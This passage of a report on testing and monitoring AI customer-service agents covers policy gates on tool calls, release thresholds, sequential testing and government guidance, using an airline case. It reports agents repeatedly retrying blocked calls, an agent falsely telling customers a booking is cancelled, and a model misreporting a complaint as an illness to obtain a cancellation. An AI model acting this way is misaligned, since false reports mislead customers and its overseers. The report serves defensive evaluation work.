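The average gain hides large differences between the gates. Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as wrong if the reference solution included the call and right if it did not. They pooled the rejections from several sets of runs and included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they had left out of the main experiment. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed only that gate from the set of five.

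| Gate | Rejections | Right | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate blocked 40 calls that the reference solution makes. The system's overall success rate still improved, so an airline that looked only at that rate would have released the gate.

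The read-first gate may be better than its 78% score suggests. If the agent tries to make a correct change without first looking up the booking, the gate correctly rejects the attempt, but the audit counts the rejection as wrong because the reference solution makes the same change.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all the gain to the cancellation gate. Its perfect precision over 161 rejections is strong evidence that it is safe to keep, but the removal figures are much weaker evidence that it produced the gain. Removing it lowered performance by only 2 points, although the four gates together had added 12.4, and removing the passenger gate, which was never wrong, appeared to add 4. The main experiment had a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so chance could explain all five figures. The audit also did not measure recall, since it covered only rejections.

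### What the agent does after a rejection

On task 39, the gate blocked the forbidden change, but the agent still failed all five runs. It kept making attempts that the gate rejected instead of finding a permitted solution. A real customer would have waited through these attempts and still not got the right result. The harness can limit this by counting rejections and passing the customer to an employee after, say, the third.

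A good recovery depends on the reason for the rejection. If the agent skipped a step, it should take that step and retry the call. If the customer has no right to the action, the agent should explain the refusal or offer an alternative that the policy allows.

The content of a rejection message makes some difference. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 τ²-Bench tasks, once with only a notice that the call had not run, and once with a message that included the broken rule and a hint.

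| | Bare message | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls, including repeats | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Actions completed later, after the agent met the requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With the hint, the agents repeated blocked calls less often and corrected more of them, but the rise in completed tasks could be due to chance. Without any gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Only the gate with the bare message significantly reduced success from that level.

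The 9.1% looks low partly because it leaves out cases where the right response was to give up the action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* instead measures whether the whole task succeeded. With three larger models and the FORGE gate, 52 of the 68 airline runs with a rejection succeeded, as did 108 of the 131 such retail runs.

The gates in the airline experiment also gave reasons, so some of the 12.4 points may come from the advice in the messages rather than from the blocking itself. Sankar and colleagues' airline success rates were 68.8% without a gate, 68.0% with the bare message and 71.2% with the hint. This is consistent with the advice having an effect, but the differences are too small to settle the question.

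Ordinary runs produce too few rejections to test rejection messages efficiently. The team can save the conversation and the database at the moment of a rejection, then restart the agent from there 50 times with each message. Because everything before the rejection is identical, any difference between the two sets of runs comes from the message or from chance. The team should do this for several different rejections, because one may be unusually easy or hard to recover from.

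### Settings where gates should add little

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in two settings where they expected no benefit. One was the retail section of τ²-Bench, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 succeeded with them, a difference well within chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

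The other setting was a multi-step test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use tools. Bad calls there usually return errors. The gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks, so the 1.5-point difference between the scores with it (51.0%) and without it (52.5%) shows how much the score varies by itself.

Both results fit the explanation that gates raise success by stopping changes a permissive tool would have made. But the retail test is small, and retail tools don't enforce every rule. In *NOMOS*, an agent working in retail without a gate made 611 changes, and 188 of them broke a handwritten rule, most often the rule on confirmation. The agent succeeded in 239 runs, but 52 of those contained a violation, which the benchmark's grader missed because the final database was correct.

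The team therefore has to count violations separately, using rules other than the gate's own. With the compiled gate, the share of retail runs that succeeded, whether or not they broke a rule, fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance. The share that succeeded without breaking a handwritten rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but this gain shrinks to 0.7 points if one reads the policy as letting a single yes cover several announced changes.

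### Other tests on the same airline tasks

Other researchers have tested their own gates on the same 50 tasks, but with different rules, agents and simulated customers, so their tests aren't exact replications.

| Source and agent | Runs per task | Success without a gate | Success with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS*, Gemma 4 26B | 5 | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| *NOMOS*, Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 22.8% | 46.8% |
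| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, GPT-5.2 | 4 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Sankar and colleagues, average of five Qwen models, with hints | 1 | 68.8% | 71.2% |

The FORGE results are the best support for the original finding, since they come from stronger models and show the same concentration of gains. The comparison covers 150 model-task pairs. In the 33 pairs where FORGE rejected at least one call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rejected call on only two tasks, so a gate could do little to improve its results.

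*PolicyGuard* reports worse results for ToolGuard, which checks calls with generated Python code. ToolGuard lowered the average success rate of all three models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the most, with its pass^4 falling from 72% to 58%. The loss came on the 26 tasks that require changing a booking. Claude completed 13 of these in all four runs without ToolGuard, but only 5 with it. ToolGuard's checks have access only to a call's arguments, not the conversation, and they blocked many legitimate changes. The paper promotes a rival method, in which a model reviews each call, but its figures show how checks can make a capable agent worse.

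The other 24 tasks require a refusal, so an agent that never changed anything could pass up to 48% of the benchmark. With their gates, Llama 3.3 70B passed 46.8% and GPT-4o mini passed 42.0%, both below that level, and Llama made only 28 changes in 250 runs. The gates prevented wrong changes, but these gains in overall success don't show that the agents became better at making the right ones.

The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gain. On eight tasks picked because they often lead to forbidden changes, Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 30 points instead of 12.4. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks likely to lead the agent to break rules, but found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, where only one of their five gates rejected anything.

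They also wrote their gates from the airline policy and tested them on the same tasks throughout. They did not test whether firmer instructions would have worked just as well. They argue that instructions can't help when a customer lies about the booking time, but the true time is in the booking record, so an instruction to check it first might help.

An airline can avoid several of these problems in its own test. Its programmers should write the gates from the policy and freeze them before they see the test tasks. The test can then compare the current agent with three variants: one with firmer instructions, one with gates that return only a rejection, and one with gates that also return the reason. The airline should report results separately for customers who are entitled to a change and those who are not.

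## Release decisions and monitoring after a change

An agent rarely stays the same for long after it passes its tests. The provider replaces the model, someone adds a sentence to the instructions, a programmer edits a tool, or managers change a rule. Any of these changes can invalidate the earlier test results, so the airline needs a fixed procedure for deciding whether to release a new version.

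A newer model can be worse at a particular job. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether search results are relevant, and counts the abilities that each new version lost. Major overhauls caused severe losses when the prompt stayed the same. In nearly all model families, the losses were much larger when the prompt led the model through a rigid series of steps. The researchers suggest that a small shift in one step can change the whole judgement. If the team uses a model to grade replies, it should therefore keep that model fixed while changing the agent.

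### What to rerun, and in what order

The change determines which tests the team has to repeat.

| Change | Deterministic tests | Runs with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in a gate | All tests of the gate, and replay of recorded calls | Tasks the rule affects, and runs restarted from its rejections |
| The code of a tool | All tests of the tool and of the gates that check it | Tasks that use the tool |
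| The instructions or a tool's description | All, since they take seconds | The whole suite, for both versions |
| The model | All | The whole suite, and many requests that the agent should refuse |

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests a lighter review for small prompt changes than for a new model. It makes sense to require fewer meetings and approvals for a small change, but not fewer test runs, because a new sentence in the instructions becomes part of every conversation.

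The cheapest tests should come first:

1. Record the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, rules and harness.
2. Run the deterministic tests, and stop if any of them fails.
3. Run a few tasks to find broken formats.
4. Run the full suite and compare the results with limits set beforehand.
5. Release the new version to a small share of customers.

Broken output formats are common enough to need a separate check. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which covers models that help run industrial equipment, considers format errors more likely than worse reasoning after an update, and easier to detect. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of data.

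The deterministic tests must pass every time. A single failure means the code or the test is wrong, and running the test again won't help.

Past incidents are a good source of such tests. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the inputs and outputs of each model call and tool call. A developer can then replay an incident by sending the model's recorded call to the new version of the tool. If the old tool cancelled a booking against the rules, the replay shows whether the new one refuses the same call. Replaying the paper's six example incidents once takes less than four milliseconds.

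In all six incidents, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the changes, because each recording contains only one input. A team therefore still needs tests near every boundary. The incidents were small and used simulated models, and the researchers wrote the faults, repairs and tests together. Replay with recorded model output also can't test a new model, because the calls come from the old one.

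### Why "every run must pass" rejects good agents

Programmers usually release software only if every test passes. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so a test of it can fail by chance. If an agent succeeds on a task 95% of the time, the probability that ten independent runs all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A test that requires all ten to succeed therefore fails about 40% of the time, even if nobody has changed anything. With 50 such tasks and one independent run of each, at least one run fails about 92% of the time.

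Teams soon learn to repeat a failed test until it passes, which makes the test less useful. With up to three attempts at the ten-run test, the agent that succeeds 95% of the time passes 94% of the time. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes 29% of the time, up from 11% with a single attempt.

*CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, takes up an earlier argument for judging groups of related cases instead of single failures or an overall average. The airline could treat the 25 wordings of the accidental-booking request as one group.

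The team can still require zero failures where code determines the result. If a cancellation that the tool should have blocked reaches the database in even one run, the tool has a fault and the release should stop.

### Comparing an interval with a limit

For everything that depends on the model, the team can set a limit in advance and compare the whole confidence interval with it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses three verdicts. The agent passes if the entire interval is at or above the limit and fails if the entire interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The next table shows an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs, with a limit of 85%.

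| Runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

In Bhardwaj's procedure, a pass leads to release, a failure blocks it, and a person decides inconclusive cases. The airline should name that person in advance and keep using the old version until they decide. It should also write down the limit before the runs begin, because a manager who has already seen a result of 84% can easily justify a limit of 83%.

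Cost is a serious obstacle. Bhardwaj calculates that 50 tasks with 100 runs each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check.

### Fixed-size and sequential tests

A *sequential test* reduces the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it is strong enough to decide. Bhardwaj adapts a method by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose a team considers a success rate of 90% acceptable and 80% too low. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting an agent whose rate is 90% and a 10% risk of passing one whose rate is 80%.

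The test score starts at zero. Each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The agent passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and fails if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. From the start of the test, the agent needs at least 20 successes to pass, while five failures in a row are enough to fail it.

Bhardwaj reports that this takes 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. But the paper's formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, and a standard fixed-size test needs about 100, so this method saves about half the runs. It takes longest when the true rate is near 85%, averaging nearly 80 runs.

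The team can't get this saving by calculating an ordinary 95% interval every few runs and stopping when the result looks clear, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten checks, the risk rises from 5% to about 19%.

Sequential tests have other drawbacks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that they can stop at a different point each time, which makes results harder to reproduce. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that can stop when the estimate is precise enough, but warns that the result can be invalid if the model changes during the test.

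Sequential tests suit quick yes-or-no checks after small edits. For a new model, the airline needs estimates of several rates and a paired comparison on the same tasks, so a fixed number of runs is better.

Bhardwaj also compares the agents' behaviour, such as which tools they call, how many steps they take and how much each run costs. In experiments with five models, this comparison detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none. Different behaviour isn't necessarily worse, since a new model may just skip a needless lookup. The airline can treat a difference as a reason to read transcripts, but not as a reason to block the release.

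### A release decision for the airline

Suppose the airline wants to switch to a new model. All the figures in this example are invented. Before the tests, the managers set four limits:

- Every deterministic test passes.
- The success rate on the 50-task suite is no more than 2 points below the current version's.
- No more than 0.6% of customers without a right to cancel get a cancellation. With 500 such requests a day, that is three a day.
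- After a rejection, the agent ends the conversation correctly at least 80% of the time, by explaining the refusal accurately or passing the customer to staff.

For the last three, the whole 95% interval has to meet the limit.

The deterministic tests pass. The success rate rises from 82% to 88%, and the paired interval for the gain runs from 1 to 11 points. The team then gives each version 1,000 different requests from customers with no right to cancel. The current version proposes a forbidden cancellation in 20 of them, and the new one in 60.

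How much a rise in forbidden proposals matters depends on the gate's recall, the share of those proposals it stops. If forbidden proposals triple, the share the gate misses has to fall to a third of its previous value to keep the number of wrong cancellations the same.

In this example, the airline's tool checks most grounds for cancellation against the records but still lets the model supply the reason for an insurance cancellation. The new model more often reports a vague complaint as an illness, and the tool blocks only 48 of its 60 forbidden proposals. Recall is therefore 80%, compared with 95% for the current version. The rate of wrong cancellations is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 2.1%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the new version fails despite its higher success rate.

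The developers then change the tool so that it sends insurance cases to staff unless the insurer has approved a claim. When they repeat the test, the tool stops all 60 forbidden proposals. There are no wrong cancellations in 1,000 requests, which puts the upper bound on their rate at 0.3%, so the version now meets the third limit.

It still fails the fourth. In 27 of the 60 rejections, the agent tells the customer that the booking is cancelled or keeps making the same call. Its recovery rate is 55% (interval 42% to 67%). The developers change the harness to show the customer the tool's actual result and to call in an employee after a second rejection. Now 57 of the 60 conversations end correctly, which is 95% (interval 86% to 98%).

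| Version | Forbidden proposals per 1,000 requests | Wrong cancellations | Rejections handled badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20 | 1 | 2 of 19 |
| New model | 60 | 12 | 22 of 48 |
| New model, stricter tool | 60 | 0 | 27 of 60 |
| New model, stricter tool and changed harness | 60 | 0 | 3 of 60 |

The last version can go ahead if it also keeps its higher success rate when the team reruns the 50-task suite. The final test should use new requests, because the developers may have tailored their fixes to the old ones. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, calls a similar reuse of test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

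Even if the tool stops every forbidden proposal, the tripled proposal rate suggests that the new model may also break rules that are not in code more often. A model that proposes more cancellations against the policy may also promise more refunds in its replies, which the tool can't prevent. The team should therefore read the new model's refusals before release.

### Releasing in stages

The airline could give the new version 5% of conversations for the first week. This sample would include about 175 customers with no right to cancel, and the agent would propose a forbidden cancellation for about ten of them. The sample is large enough to reveal a serious fault, such as a tool that rejects every call, but not a small change in a rate.

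A team can also start by limiting which tools or systems the agent uses. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025. Only GovTech employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. GovTech built central logging and other controls during this phase, before it began including other agencies.

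The airline also needs to be able to reverse the change. It should save the old model version, instructions, tools and harness as one set, because the old model may work badly with instructions written for the new one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that reversing a successful upgrade can lose more abilities than the upgrade did. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the airline may have to fall back on human staff.

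### What to watch in use

After release, the airline no longer has an answer key for each request, but its logs still contain useful signs of trouble.

| What to count | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|
| Rejected calls, by rule | More forbidden proposals, or a rule that is too strict |
| Repeated calls after a rejection or error | An unclear message or a faulty tool |
| Transfers to staff | Harder requests, or an agent that gives up too soon |
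| Actions that staff later reverse | Wrong actions that the checks allowed |
| Mistakes in a random sample of allowed actions | A missing rule, a wrong rule or wrong records |

The airline should divide each count by the number of conversations and report the resulting rate separately for each version of the agent. It should also count rejections separately for each rule, because a fall under one rule can hide a rise under another.

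A second program can check every cancellation overnight against the rules that depend only on records. A different programmer should write this program from the policy. Staff can then review a random sample of the actions that need judgement. They should also sample refusals, which may leave no tool call in the log.

IMDA recommends automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated calls, with a planned response to each. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent until a person has looked at it. IMDA also recommends monitoring how often human reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If reviewers approve everything within seconds, they probably aren't reading the requests.

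The airline also needs to rerun its tests on a schedule, because a hosted model can change without notice. According to the International Network, a provider may serve a weaker version of a model because of compressed numbers, software errors or changed settings, and average scores may not reveal it. Princeton University recommends testing at regular intervals for this reason.

A single changed result is weak evidence of an update by the provider. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had changed something. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the failure equally well. Repeated runs on both days would have given much better evidence.

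The airline could rerun a fixed set of tasks every night with the same database, instructions and settings. At the usual 5% significance level, a nightly test would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the airline acts only when a second batch of runs confirms the first, it can expect about one.

### When rejections fall

Suppose the cancellation gate rejects about 30 calls a day and the number drops to 10. If nothing had changed, the count would typically stay between about 19 and 41, so something probably has. The model may have become better at following the policy, or the gate may have broken. The airline can test each explanation separately.

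| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model proposes fewer forbidden cancellations | Rerun the fixed set of forbidden requests and count the proposals |
| The gate lets forbidden calls through | Send it forbidden calls on test bookings, all of which it should reject |
| Calls reach the tool by another route | Match every cancellation by the agent in the database to a call that the gate allowed |
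| Fewer customers ask for forbidden cancellations | Count these requests in a sample of conversations |
| The agent refuses too many customers | Check a sample of refusals against the policy |

The test calls are worth sending every hour because they need no model and can reveal a broken gate before customers are affected. A rise in rejections also needs investigating, because the model may have become worse or an update to the records may have made the gate reject customers who qualify.

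### What official guidance recommends

Government guidance supports both repeated testing and firm limits on what agents can do, but much of it is voluntary or still in draft.

IMDA's framework, updated in May and June 2026, comes closest to the airline's procedure. It advises organisations to run tests several times on varied data and to prefer deterministic limits. For example, they should use access controls to make a forbidden tool unavailable instead of telling the agent in a prompt not to use it. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos divides support tickets by risk. An agent handles the 60% that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

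Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical. They recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also advise teams to release agents in phases, be able to return to an earlier version, and prioritise reviewing cases where a safeguard stopped an action. Until testing methods mature, they say, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly".

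The International Network recommends running each test item several times and recording the model version, provider and settings. It excludes agent evaluations from the scope of its document but states that many of the practices apply to them too. It also refers to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers' model evaluations to be reproducible.

In January 2026, the US agency NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices for testing models and agents. A second draft followed in August, with NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describing a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to their own systems.

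In its response to the January draft, Princeton University objects that the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reliability thresholds to inform release decisions, as they do for aircraft systems. The case for repeated runs is strong, but thresholds are harder to standardise because an error rate that is acceptable for seat changes would be far too high for cancellations. Aviation likewise sets different targets for failures with different consequences.
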